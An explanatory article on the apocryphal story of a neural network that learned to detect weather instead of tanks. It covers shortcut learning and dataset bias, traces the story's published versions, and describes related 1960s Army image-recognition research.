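# The story of the neural network that learned the weather instead of tanks

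## The story and why the network passed its test

The tank story is about machine learning, in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In the usual telling, the US Army wants a neural network (a program built from many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells) to spot tanks in photographs. The network does very well on the researchers' pictures but badly on the Army's, because it has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Teachers and textbook writers have repeated the story since at least the early 1990s, mostly as a warning about careless data collection.

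No one has found a report of the event by anyone who took part in the project or had its records. The blogger Jeff Kaufman looked for one and, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), thought it pretty likely that somebody had made the story up to illustrate a common mistake, though he later added a 1964 paper as a possible source. The web essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* compared more than twenty tellings and concluded that the event "probably never happened". Whether or not the Army made the mistake, it is a real one and simple enough to explain in full.

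Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the best-known version in *Magical Categories*, an August 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. He said he had met the story in several forms and had never found a source. In his telling, researchers have 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They train the network on 50 of each until it classifies them all correctly, and it then classifies the other 100 correctly too. They hand the network to the Pentagon, which soon returns it, complaining that it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

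The network's perfect score on 100 photographs it had never seen needs explaining. The researchers had followed careful research practice, but the check did not reveal the fault.

### How a network can learn the weather

A program that assigns each input to one of several classes is a classifier. The one in the story has two classes, "tank" and "no tank". Some tellings, though not Yudkowsky's, make it a perceptron, the early trainable network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. Its working part is the threshold unit. Take a photograph as a list of N brightness values, x₁ to x_N, one for each point. The unit multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "tank" if the sum passes a set value θ:

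w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Nx_N > θ

The weights come from the training set, a collection of examples labeled with the right answers. The procedure goes through the pictures one by one and changes nothing when the unit gets a picture right. When the unit misses a tank, the procedure raises each weight in proportion to the brightness at its point, and when the unit reports a tank that is not there, the procedure lowers the weights in the same way. Each correction also changes the threshold. If any set of weights gets the whole training set right, the procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. But many different sets may get it right, and the guarantee does not cover which of them the procedure finds.

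A very simple unit can do the job in the story. If each of the N points has the same weight, −1/N, and the threshold θ is −120, the unit answers "tank" whenever the picture's average brightness is below 120, and it has no information about shapes.

In one setting a threshold unit wired straight to the picture can do nothing better. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, looked at units whose answer must not depend on where in the picture a thing stands. Suppose that shifting the whole picture never changes the answer (points pushed off one edge come back at the other). Then the inequality above holds for all N shifted copies of a picture or for none of them. Add up the N inequalities, and each point's brightness meets each weight exactly once, which gives

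(w₁ + … + w_N) × (x₁ + … + x_N) > Nθ

The positions no longer matter, so the unit can only compare the total brightness with a fixed number. Minsky and Papert proved this for black-and-white figures, where the total is the number of lit points, or the figure's area. The same addition works for shades of grey.

This makes the story plausible for the very simplest machine, but it is easy to take too far. A network can fit a real training set without giving the same answer under every possible shift. Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark I, also had 512 intermediate units between its 400 photocells and its outputs, each connected to several photocells. The theorem does not cover units that can combine several points before the weighing starts.

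### What the held-out test catches

A perfect score on the training set is weak evidence that a network has learned anything general, because it may have only memorized the answers. Yudkowsky describes this possibility as 100 special cases: photo 1 yes, photo 2 no, and so on. Even small networks can do this. The information theorist Thomas Cover showed that a threshold unit with K weights can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, for fewer than about 2K examples. In theory, each output of the Mark I, which had 512 adjustable weights, could therefore have fit arbitrary labels for about a thousand pictures, and the story has only 100 in training.

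Fitting the peculiarities of the training examples in this way is called overfitting. Researchers usually guard against it with a held-out test, using examples they collected in the same way but kept out of training. A network that has only memorised its training pictures has to guess at new ones, and the chance of guessing 100 yes-or-no answers correctly is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly one in 10³⁰. So the researchers in Yudkowsky's version could be quite sure that their network had found some real regularity in the photographs, but they were wrong about which one.

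The photographs alone could not have determined whether the network learned to recognize tanks or clouds. Yudkowsky calculates that there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 points, and 2 raised to the power of that number ways to sort them into "tank" and "no tank". Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining sortings. After 100 or even 200 examples, an enormous number are left, including one that goes by tanks and one that goes by clouds. Which one a network ends up with depends on its design and how it learns.

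### What it cannot catch

The held-out photographs came from the same set of 200 as the training photographs. In both halves, every tank was photographed under cloud and every empty wood in sun, so a rule based on the weather was bound to do equally well on both. Shuffling the photographs before dividing them would not have helped, because a random split makes the two halves alike, including in accidental patterns such as this one.

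*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of the problem and counts the "tank legend" among its older names. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on held-out data of the same kind but fails when conditions change. The term can also refer to the feature behind the rule, here the brightness of the sky, which predicts the label in the collected pictures but has no lasting link to tanks. The researchers trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In all the training pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the positions.

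At least three rules would have passed the held-out test in that experiment: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white points, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no amount of testing on the same kind of data can tell the three apart. Counting white points amounts to measuring brightness, as in the tank story, but their network did not use that rule. An accidental difference in brightness therefore makes a shortcut possible but does not guarantee that a network will use it, so the outcome in the tank story was not inevitable.

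Only a field test can separate such rules. That means new examples that someone collects separately, under other conditions, as the Pentagon does in the story. The underlying trouble is dataset bias, a systematic difference between the data that people collected and the situations in which they mean to use the classifier. It is a different fault from overfitting, and the two leave different traces:

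| What the network has learned | Training pictures | Held-out pictures | Field pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training pictures by heart | all right | about half right | about half right |
| The weather | all right | all or nearly all right | about half right, if tanks and weather no longer go together |
| What a tank looks like | all right | nearly all right | nearly all right |

Storytellers often confuse memorising the training pictures with learning the weather in them, as *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out. Some, including Andrew Ilachinski in his 2001 book on cellular automata, describe a network that learns every image in the database but does no better than chance on images outside the training set. They blame the failure on the clouds and shadows in the tank pictures. If those other images came from the same database, this explanation contradicts the result, because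 a network that had learned the clouds would have passed. Failure on held-out pictures points to memorising instead. The explanation works only if the new images came from somewhere else, in which case the network failed a field test and the story leaves out the held-out test.

### The same thing in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Each photograph has an average brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Brightness follows a bell curve centred on 90 for the cloudy pictures and 150 for the sunny ones, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. The network has learned to answer "tank" when a photograph's average brightness is below 120.

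That cut-off lies three standard deviations from either centre, so each picture falls on the expected side of it with a probability of about 99.87%. The chance that all 100 held-out pictures do so is 0.99865 to the power of 100, or about 87%. A network that had learned nothing about tanks would therefore probably get a perfect held-out score. Collecting more pictures in the same way would not have revealed the problem. With 10,000 held-out photographs, the network would make about 13 or 14 mistakes, and the researchers would be more confident than before.

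In the field the score depends on how often the weather still matches the old pattern, with cloud over the tanks and sun over the empty woods. If it does so in a share m of the pictures, the accuracy is

0.99865 × m + 0.00135 × (1 − m)

When weather and tanks are independent and half of the pictures contain a tank, m is one half and the accuracy is exactly 50%, as in the Pentagon's complaint. If the weather matches the old pattern 60% of the time, the accuracy is about 60%. A tester with 100 pictures might not give that result much weight, since guessing gets 60 or more right about 3% of the time. If the Army photographed its tanks in the sun and its empty woods under cloud, the network would be wrong almost every time.

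A network can score 50% without guessing at random. Suppose the Pentagon took all its pictures on one sunny day, half of them with tanks. The network would answer "no tank" to almost every picture and still be right half the time. Anyone who checked the individual answers, and not only the total, would see this pattern.

### Taking the pictures differently

Repairing a classifier of this kind afterwards is hard because one has to know what to repair. *ShortcutProbe* (2025), a paper on finding accidental features, describes the difficulty of telling a robust model from one that is "right for the wrong reasons" when no one has recorded the accidental feature. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) require each example to be labelled for the accidental feature as well as for its class.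 For the tank photographs, someone would have to note the weather in each picture, and a researcher who thought to do that would probably have seen the problem already.

It is easier to photograph scenes with and without tanks on the same days, in random order, in the first place. Random order matters even within a single day. In Blay Whitby's 2012 version of the story, the photographer takes pictures of the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, and the network learns the angle of the shadows. The pictures also have to stay mixed when the film is developed, since Marvin Minsky told a version in which the two rolls had been developed differently.

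People skip randomizing the order of the photographs because it is quicker to photograph all the tanks first than to drive a tank in and out of a wood all day. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose helpers had photographed insects one species at a time for similar reasons, ended up with a classifier that relied on the bubbles in the preserving alcohol. His advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". Random order breaks the link between the label and anything that changes from hour to hour, whether or not anyone has thought of it. It doesn't help with things that stayed the same throughout the collection, such as the kind of forest, so a field test in different terrain is still necessary.

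In the example with the invented figures, a coin toss before each exposure would put tanks and empty woods equally often under cloud and in sun. The cut-off at 120 would then sort about half of the training pictures correctly, so training would not favor it. A network that learned it anyway would score about 50% on the held-out photographs, and the researchers would have discovered the failure before the Pentagon did.

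## The published versions and where their sources lead

People have set the tank story anywhere from the early days of the perceptron, around 1960, to the Gulf War of 1991. The oldest known versions date from 1991 and 1992. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the pseudonymous Gwern Branwen, collects versions up to 2017. A dated text shows that the story was going around by then, though it may be much older. When two versions agree on the number of photographs or on the weather over the tanks, one writer may have taken the story from the other, or both from the same source.

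### The first tellings, 1991 to 1994

The oldest known telling was probably on television, in the fourth episode of *The Machine that Changed the World* (Linde, 1992), a five-part history of the computer by the Boston station WGBH and the BBC. The episode was about artificial intelligence, and a synopsis lists "Selective training - tank recognition failure" between a vehicle that learned to drive itself and NetTalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. Branwen dates the broadcast to 8 November 1991, but *The Thinking Machine* (2010), a page in the online television catalogue TheTVDB, dates the American broadcast to 27 April 1992. British viewers saw the series in 1991 as *The Dream Machine*, with different narration and editing, and the recording that Branwen cites is in German. The 1991 date is therefore correct only if the British episode also included the tanks, which is likely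 but unproven.

Branwen suspects that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, was already telling the story by then. Dreyfus published it twice in 1992, in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, an article written with his brother Stuart, and in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a revision of his 1972 book, which had not included the story. In both texts the army wants a network to find tanks partly hidden behind trees. The researchers photograph a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. They train a network on some of the pictures, and it classifies the rest correctly. To make sure, they take more pictures in the same wood, and the network fails completely. Someone then notices that the original pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one. Neither text mentions the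 Pentagon or gives any numbers. The weather is also reversed in Yudkowsky's version, where the tanks are photographed under cloud.

Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* that the article introduces the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", while the book leaves out "the legend of", so its readers had no hint that the story might be untrue. Connectionism is the attempt to get intelligence out of networks of simple units. Kaufman writes that Dreyfus dropped the word, which assumes that the article came first. Both texts are from 1992, and their wording does not show which was written first. If the book was, the brothers added "legend" later.

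The book is more careful than the article in one respect. It says the network had "apparently" learned the difference between a forest with shadows and one without, while the article omits "apparently". The book also says the researchers photographed the tanks "on a later day", which prepares the reader for the explanation. Dreyfus gave no source in either text.

Erich Harth included the story in *The Creative Loop* (1993), a book about the brain. In April 1994, Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell told it in a tutorial on using neural networks to interpret chemical measurements. Their source was a discussion "some time ago" on the BBC television science series *Horizon*. In their version, too, the pictures with tanks are sunny and those without are overcast.

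*Horizon* cannot count as a second, independent source unless someone finds the episode. Goodacre and his colleagues named no episode or year, and Branwen quotes their account without identifying one. The chemists may have watched *The Dream Machine* and misremembered the title. The BBC had co-produced it, the date fits, and *Horizon* was an obvious name to give a half-remembered BBC science programme. The weather in their account also matches Dreyfus's version. But *Horizon* was a separate series and could have made its own film about neural networks.

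A few months later the story came up in RISKS Digest (1994), an online newsletter about the dangers of computer systems. Contributors were discussing whether a bank could hide redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods, inside a neural network. Fernando Pereira of AT&T Bell Laboratories replied that nobody needs to understand a network's weights to judge it. He said its developers should document how it behaves on held-out data and hand that data over for checking.

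Pereira then added a "possibly apocryphal story" in which testing on held-out data had not revealed a network's flaw. A US defence contractor had trained the network to find tanks, and it spotted even camouflaged ones mostly hidden by vegetation. But on new images from the client, it did no better than chance. The tank images in both the training and test sets had differed from the others in average intensity, and the network had learned only that difference. Pereira asked if anyone knew whether this had happened or was "urban folklore". Branwen's collection contains no reply.

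Pereira didn't mention weather, and in Dreyfus's version the network's mistake depended on shadows. By 1994, the story existed in two different forms, and people on both sides were calling it a legend or possibly apocryphal. Two or three years is a short time for an invented story to change that much and lose its author, so it was probably older than the texts. Some people's memories also suggest this. Chris Brew told Branwen in 2017 that he had heard it in 1984, with pigeons instead of a neural network. An anonymous reader heard it in 1990 from a lecturer on a master's course. The same reader remembered reading about a project with American defence money in which the network had to separate Russian, European and American tanks. It learned to find trees, because the Russian tanks stood in forests and the American ones on open ground. Both recorded these memories long afterwards, so they are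 weaker evidence of a date than a printed page.

The texts may cluster around 1992 more because of renewed interest in neural networks than because of anything that happened shortly before. Research on them had revived in the later 1980s after long neglect, so a warning about training them had a far larger audience by 1990 than in the 1970s.

### The version with 200 photographs

In the surviving quotations, none of these early tellers said how many photographs there were. The familiar numbers first appear in the version Neil Fraser put on his personal website in 1998. In his story, set in the 1980s, the Pentagon wants to fit its tanks with a camera and a computer that will warn the crew of threats, such as an enemy tank behind a tree. The rest of the plot is the one Yudkowsky told ten years later, with the same 100 photographs of each kind and the tanks photographed under cloud. In Fraser's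 version, the researchers lock the held-out half of the photographs in a vault. The Pentagon is pleased with the result but a little suspicious, so it commissions another set, on which the network's answers are random. Fraser added that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter".

Linda Null and Julia Lobur's textbook *The Essentials of Computer Organization and Architecture* (2003) tells a version that is clearly borrowed. Like Fraser's, it has two groups of 100 pictures with half of each kept "secret", and the Pentagon's suspicion leads to more pictures and random results. In Fraser's version the military ends up as "the proud owner of a multi-million dollar mainframe computer" that can recognise sunshine, and in Null and Lobur's the government is "the proud owner of a very expensive neural net" that can do the same. Both end by remarking that nobody can understand a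 network above a certain size, which is a few dozen neurons for Fraser and 10 to 20 for Null and Lobur. Null and Lobur either worked from Fraser's page or shared an earlier source with him, so their version is not independent evidence for the story.

Null and Lobur made two changes. They dropped Fraser's "might be apocryphal" and state flatly that the US military carried out such a project. They also describe a network with one output for every point of the picture, which should be one where the point belongs to a tank and zero elsewhere. This does not fit the story's ending, because a network that went by the colour of the sky could guess that a picture contained a tank but could not mark which points the tank covered, and the researchers would have seen the problem during training. The passage was still in the third edition of 2014.

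Yudkowsky's 2008 version also belongs to this family and, like Fraser's, puts the tanks under cloud. Dreyfus had put them in sunshine, as had Goodacre and his colleagues. Vasant Dhar and Roger Stein did the same in a 1997 book on decision software. After Fraser, most people who told the story with tanks in one set of pictures and none in the other put the tanks under cloud. David Gerhard did so in a 2003 technical report on measuring musical pitch, where he called the story probably apocryphal and noted that many versions existed online. Dennis Polis did so in *God, Science and Mind* (2012).

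In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen argues that Dreyfus gave the story its standard form, and that careful writers who met a variant would correct it by going back to his text. Dreyfus may well have done more than anyone to make the story known in the 1990s. But a writer who went back to his text would have put the tanks in sunshine, and most later writers kept them under clouds.

The story had reached the defence press by 2008. Defense One's *Neural nets find niche*, an article on why the American military had lost enthusiasm for neural networks, says the network relied on the colour of the sky. Its reporter wrote that almost everyone in the field had heard the story, and that it "might be apocryphal". The reporter had spoken to military contractors and to scientists at the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Office of Naval Research. These people were more likely than most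 to know of a real case, but the article doesn't cite any of them as a source for the story. That is at most weak evidence that there was no real case, since the reporter may never have asked them.

### Russian tanks, plywood tanks and tanks that open fire

Other tellers changed the network's task. In a 2000 tutorial for neural network software, Daniel Franklin and Philippe Crochat had it learn to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The army had photographed the Soviet tanks on a bright sunny day and the American ones under cloud. USS Clueless' *Stardate 20011113.1448* (2001), a blog post, reverses the lighting. Its network must find Warsaw Pact tanks in aerial photographs, and learns that NATO tanks have shadows and Warsaw Pact tanks do not. In the post, someone solves the puzzle by analysing the contents of the network. Fraser's whole point had been that this was practically impossible.

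Notes for a lecture at Rice University in March 2002 move the story to the Gulf War, where unmanned tanks were to identify and destroy enemy tanks. The pictures of friendly tanks were glamour shots under a blue sky, and those of enemy tanks were blurred spy photographs. The unmanned tanks did nothing on bright days and fired at everything on hazy days. Gordon Rugg, in *Using Statistics* (2007), introduced the story as probably an urban legend. In his version, the NATO tanks were in sunny Arizona and the Warsaw Pact tanks were on the steppes in winter. The researchers discovered the problem during a demonstration for the military that would decide their next round of funding.

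Versions of this kind make the accident easier to believe. Researchers photographing their own tanks could have taken pictures with and without tanks in both sunny and cloudy weather, but they had no such control over pictures of Soviet tanks. The extra explanation does not always help, though. Alexander Harrowell wrote in September 2017 that a 1980s network had failed to find Soviet tanks in reconnaissance pictures because the Red Army usually trained in good weather and satellites could see the tanks only when the sky was clear. If satellites got usable pictures only under a clear sky, the pictures without tanks were sunny too, and the network could not have used the weather to tell them apart.

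In 2006 the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles told a version, which she called "well-known and perhaps apocryphal", in which the army wants to distinguish real tanks from plywood cutouts. The researchers film the two on different days, one overcast and one clear, and discover the mistake when they test the network on real and fake tanks in the same landscape. In 2015 the Reddit user mantrap2 recalled that the US Army had tested image-recognising missiles in the 1980s. According to the post, they did very well in northern Germany and very badly elsewhere because the system had picked out trees with tank-like features. Other vehicles in the same forests also set it off, while tanks in the desert did not. The post reads as a memory of the period, but mantrap2 did not claim to have worked on the tests.

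The best-known recent teller is Tomaso Poggio, who directed the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT. In October 2017 Heather Murphy of the *New York Times* wrote about two Stanford researchers who had trained a program to guess from photographs whether people were gay. Poggio told her the tank story to show that such a program may respond to something nobody intended. In his version, the Army's program distinguished American tanks from Russian ones with 100% accuracy, and analysts realised only later that the American tanks had stood in the sun and the Russian ones under cloud. Murphy called the story a "classic parable" without saying whether it happened. The same article reported that a researcher named Cox had found that gay people tended to post better photographs on dating sites, a difference a program could pick up without learning anything about faces.

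The table compares thirteen versions. "Not given" means the teller named no period, although a mention of the Warsaw Pact or of perceptrons may hint at one.

| Date and teller | Supposed period | What the network had to tell apart | Shortcut | How the error came to light | Does the teller doubt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, Hubert Dreyfus, in the article with Stuart Dreyfus and in his own book | early days of neural networks | a wood with tanks and without | weather (tanks in sun) | new pictures of the same wood | "legend" in the article; no doubt in the book |
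| 1994, Goodacre, Neal and Kell | not given | forest with tanks and without | weather (tanks in sun) | a new set of pictures | no; they credit *Horizon* |
| 1994, Pereira in RISKS Digest | not given | scenes with tanks and without | average brightness | new images from the client | yes; he asks if it happened |
| 1998, Fraser | 1980s | trees with tanks and without | weather (tanks under cloud) | a second set of pictures for the Pentagon | "might be apocryphal" |
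| 2001, USS Clueless | not given | Warsaw Pact and NATO tanks | shadows (NATO tanks in sun) | wrong answers in tests, then analysis of the network | no |
| 2002, Rice University lecture | Gulf War | friendly and enemy tanks | photo quality and weather | unmanned tanks fired at everything or nothing | no |
| 2003, Null and Lobur | not given | landscapes with tanks and without | weather (tanks under cloud) | more pictures after the Pentagon grew suspicious | no |
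| 2006, Hayles | not given | real and plywood tanks | clouds | a test with both in one landscape | "perhaps apocryphal" |
| 2007, Rugg | not given | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | weather (NATO tanks in sun) | a demonstration for the military | "probably an urban legend" |
| 2011, Minsky | not given | forest with camouflaged tanks and without | film development | someone noticed within hours | no |
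| 2012, Whitby | not given | scenes with tanks and without | time of day, through the angle of the shadows | the network reported a tank that a dune hid completely | "urban myth" |
| 2015, mantrap2 on Reddit | 1980s | tanks and other things, for missiles | forest or open ground | tests in other terrain | no |
| 2017, Poggio in the *New York Times* | not given | American and Russian tanks | brightness (American tanks in sun) | analysts realised later | the reporter calls it a "parable" |

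### Copying from the page and telling from memory

Some of these people, including Null and Lobur, clearly had a text in front of them. Someone copying a text keeps its phrases and numbers, even unimportant ones. Hugh Cartwright's 2000 book on data analysis repeats the passage by Goodacre and his colleagues almost word for word, including the mention of *Horizon*.

Most of the other versions share a plot but hardly any wording. They always have a military purpose, a tank, an excellent result and then an embarrassing, slightly silly explanation. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* lists more than a dozen points on which the tellers disagree, including the country, the terrain, the position of the camera and even whether the machine was a neural network. Branwen concludes that "Almost every aspect of the tank story which could vary does vary."

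The versions disagree about which pictures were sunny and which were cloudy, a good sign that people were retelling the story from memory. The joke works either way round, so someone who remembers it has no reason to remember which was which. The dates also conflict. Dreyfus put the events in the early days of neural networks, Fraser put them in the 1980s, and the Rice lecturer in 2002 put them in the last war. Ilachinski wrote in 2001 that the Army had done it "recently". Most people probably heard the story without a date and supplied a period that seemed natural.

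Thom Blake, who tried to trace the story in 2011, had heard it in a computer ethics class and at academic conferences. Lecturers pass on an anecdote like this without a reference, and students who become lecturers repeat it.

Branwen takes the contradictions as a sign that the story is an urban legend, along with its moral, its respectable institution and the missing witnesses. The contradictions are very good evidence that people passed the story on by word of mouth, but weaker evidence that nothing happened, because true stories change in the same way. Branwen's essay contains an example of a true story changing. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published an experiment with a program that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They had trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice. In June 2017 Evgeniy Nikolaychuk retold this as an accident. The retelling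 left out the deliberate bad training after only about a year, although the original paper was easy to find, but the program that looked at snow was real.

Agreement among the versions would also prove little, since one invented text can produce many faithful copies. Comparing versions can show that Null and Lobur add nothing to Fraser, and that Pereira probably did not get the story from Dreyfus. To settle whether the story is true, somebody would still have to find the project or show that it could not have existed.

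### Where the citations stop

The references soon run out. Cartwright cites Goodacre and his colleagues, who refer to an unnamed television programme. The only printed work they cited in that passage was a textbook on neural networks for chemists, to support the general point about badly chosen data. Dreyfus, Fraser, and Null and Lobur gave no source. Polis attached a footnote, but Branwen could see only part of the book and could not tell what it cited. Minsky said only that the tank incident happened at "one of our research institutions". In the same video he told another anecdote, about a machine that learned to tell Bach's chorales from those of students, and said that he had found the trick himself by looking through a friend's data.

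Commenters on the discussion site LessWrong tried several leads. One document credited the story to David Skapura's textbook *Building Neural Networks* (1996), but a commenter who searched the text online found no mention of clouds or camouflaged tanks. The book has a passage on classifying tanks in radar images, which do not depend on sunshine. It also describes a system for recognising aeroplanes that made mistakes near the ground because it had learned only to look for the darkest part of the picture. This resembles the error in the tank story, and whoever wrote the citation may have combined the two passages.

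Another commenter proposed a November 1993 report on the collection of military images at Fort Carson in Colorado as the story's origin. Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, ruled it out because Dreyfus had published the story the year before. He gave three reasons for thinking the story was invented. The earliest tellers already called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, although the events could then have been only five to ten years old. The story also lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts of the day. And although many people would have worked on such a project, none had come forward to correct the record.

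Kaufman withdrew his argument about the dates in 2017, when a reader pointed him to work from the early 1960s. Thirty years between the event and the first text is long enough for a true story to turn into a legend. The story is flattering, which is a reason for caution, but experts do make this mistake, as Dietterich's insect photographs show. The lack of a witness is the strongest of the three reasons for doubt, though it would count for more if the work had been public, and military research often was not.

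*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a longer search, in which Branwen and several others looked for an original report for more than five years without finding one. To explain why this failure matters, Branwen compares the tank story with the common claim that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. That claim is wrong, but it can be traced to a 1955 proposal for ten people to spend two months on artificial intelligence in the hope of a significant advance. Branwen argues that a distorted true story can usually be traced to such a document, often an obscure one, whereas the tank story can be traced only as far as Dreyfus or television.

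The comparison is only partly fair, because the Dartmouth organisers were asking for money and had good reason to circulate their proposal. A contractor whose tank detector had turned out to detect the weather would have had less reason to publish, and the Army could have kept the report secret. Branwen answers that, after half a century, such a programme should have left declassified reports or published offshoots. A lost report therefore becomes less likely every year, though it remains possible.

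Doubts about the story have also spread. On 31 December 2017, Mateos (2017) recommended Branwen's essay to the nettime mailing list as "a quite good research article on the topic". Yet the essay has also become the main support for an official-looking record of the event, even though its title includes the words "urban legend".

### Incident 29

The AI Incident Database, which collects cases in which AI systems have caused harm or nearly done so, lists the tank story as Incident 29. The entry, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, calls the story "potentially apocryphal" and describes a network that was supposed to distinguish types of tank. It names the United States Government as both the alleged developer of the system and the party it harmed. It gives the date of the incident as 20 September 2011 and marks that date as not estimated.

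In Branwen's essay, that is the date on which Thom Blake wrote that the story was "Probably apocryphal" and that he had been unable to track it down. The database gives it as the date of the incident, presumably because an editor took the first precise date they saw, but Dreyfus had published the story nearly twenty years earlier.

The entry is based on three reports, none of them a witness's account. One is a copy of Branwen's essay. Another is an online discussion of a talk about AI disasters, and the excerpt on the entry's page is about a simulation of a long space flight. The third is the database's own list of incidents that its editors had downgraded to "issues" after tightening their definition. In that list, the AI Incident Database (2022) names Incident 29 as another candidate for downgrading, because the story may be apocryphal.

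An automatic classifier that uses a standard list of AI risks has put the entry in the category for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals or values. That is an odd category for a program that failed to recognize tanks. In 2026 the entry was still listed as an incident.

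## 1960s research on recognising tanks in aerial photographs

About thirty years before the story appeared in print, the US Army paid for research on machines that could find tanks in photographs. Reconnaissance cameras were producing more film than human interpreters could examine, so several contractors worked on imagery screening, in which a machine picks out the aerial photographs worth a closer look. The project closest to the story was the Philco Corporation's work for the Army Signal Corps in Blue Bell, Pennsylvania.

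### Philco's classifier

Laveen Kanal, who helped design the project, described it in a 1991 foreword that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes. In 1962 and 1963 he and his colleagues wanted to use several layers of threshold units but knew of no reliable way to train them. A single unit can be trained by correcting its weights after each mistake. In a network with several layers, nobody knows what the middle units should output, so the trainer cannot tell which of them to correct. Rosenblatt and two co-authors had written about the problem, but Kanal found their paper "murky indeed".

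Philco's engineers avoided the difficulty by calculating the weights from statistics. Kanal and Randall's *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964) described a two-level procedure for detecting complex targets in aerial photographs. Threshold units, each connected to a small patch of the picture, output yes or no depending on whether the patch contained a certain pattern of light and dark points. The patches overlapped, so an outline that crossed the border of one could lie wholly inside another. The first level of decision units combined these outputs using weights and classified each area by whether it resembled part of a target. The second level combined the local decisions in the same way to produce the final result.

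A unit connected to a patch can respond to a corner or a short edge, which is a first step towards recognising shapes. Minsky and Papert's theorem therefore does not apply to this design.

Kanal did not name the formula for the weights, but a simple one shows the principle. Suppose that each point in a patch is either lit or dark, and that the points vary independently. Let p be the share of tank samples in which a given point is lit, and q the share of the other samples. The best weight for that point is then

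w = ln [ p(1 − q) / q(1 − p) ]

A point that is lit in 60% of the tank samples and 20% of the others gets a weight of ln 6, or about 1.8. A point that is lit equally often in both gets zero. The engineer works out all the weights from a single count, without adjusting them after mistakes. But the formula gives a nonzero weight to any point that is lit more often in one set of samples than the other, whatever the cause. If the sun lit a point more often in the tank pictures, that point would get a positive weight just as if a gun barrel had lit it.

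Branwen read the 1964 paper and found that it reports no failure and mentions no field trial or further tests that could have exposed one. Branwen says the number of pictures matches the story but does not quote the figures. The match is weak evidence of a link, because round numbers such as 50 or 100 are common in small experiments. If the familiar 200 photographs came from Philco, the figure would also have had to be passed on by word of mouth for more than thirty years before Fraser wrote it down.

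Kanal later wrote that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports of the project, which had been unclassified until then, and that he and his colleagues could not publish the results. The Army then gave the money it had promised them to a group working on coherent optical filtering, which uses lenses and a beam of pure light to search a whole photograph at once for a shape. Some years later, Kanal, Randall and their colleague T. J. Harley published an article arguing that their own approach had been better.

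Kanal's account is first-hand testimony about a real Army project to recognise tanks, and it contradicts the story, in which the network is useless. But he was recalling his own design work nearly thirty years later, and he gave no error rates. He took the secrecy as a sign of success, but an army might equally want to hide how badly its reconnaissance equipment worked. The project could also have lost its funding because of disappointing results, though nothing in his account suggests it.

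The classification helps explain why nobody corrected the story in public. If people were saying that the Army's network had only learned the weather, the engineers who could have refuted them were not free to publish their results. Branwen conjectures that the rumour began with a remark the computer scientist Edward Fredkin made at a talk on this project.

### What the Laplacian removes

In its introduction, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* claims that the research behind the story could not have had the flaw the story describes, because the researchers had built their training set correctly. Branwen is more cautious in the detailed discussion, writing that it is "not clear" that the Philco classifier could have learned overall brightness, and that the photographs "appear" to come from similar lighting conditions.

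Part of the argument rests on how Philco prepared the pictures. Before classifying a photograph, the engineers applied an operation called the Laplacian and turned the result into black and white. The Laplacian replaces the brightness of each point by four times that brightness minus the sum of its four neighbours:

L = 4 × centre − (left + right + above + below)

If a point has a brightness of 100 and its four neighbours have 60 each, the result is (4 × 100) − (4 × 60) = 160. Brightening the whole picture by 50 changes the values to 150 and 110, but the result is still 600 − 440 = 160. The result is zero on evenly lit ground, where a point and its neighbours are equally bright, at any level of brightness. It is also zero where the brightness rises steadily from one side of the picture to the other.

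Halving the contrast does change the result. If the point drops to 50 and its neighbours to 30, the Laplacian gives 200 − 120 = 80. In general, if every brightness value I becomes aI + b, then

L(aI + b) = aL(I)

The added brightness b disappears, but the contrast factor a remains and affects the next step, where the engineers use a cut-off to decide which points to mark as edges. With a fixed cut-off of 100, the point in the example is marked as an edge at full contrast but not at half contrast.

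A 1962 Philco report, which Branwen quotes, says the Laplacian removes the "absolute brightness scale". It does remove a constant added to the whole picture, but not a difference in contrast, and sunny and cloudy days differ in both brightness and contrast. Sunlight also casts shadows with sharp edges, which are absent under an overcast sky. If sunlit ground has a brightness of 100 and a shadow on it 40, a sunlit point at the edge of the shadow has three neighbours at 100 and one at 40, so the Laplacian gives 4 × 100 − 340 = 60.

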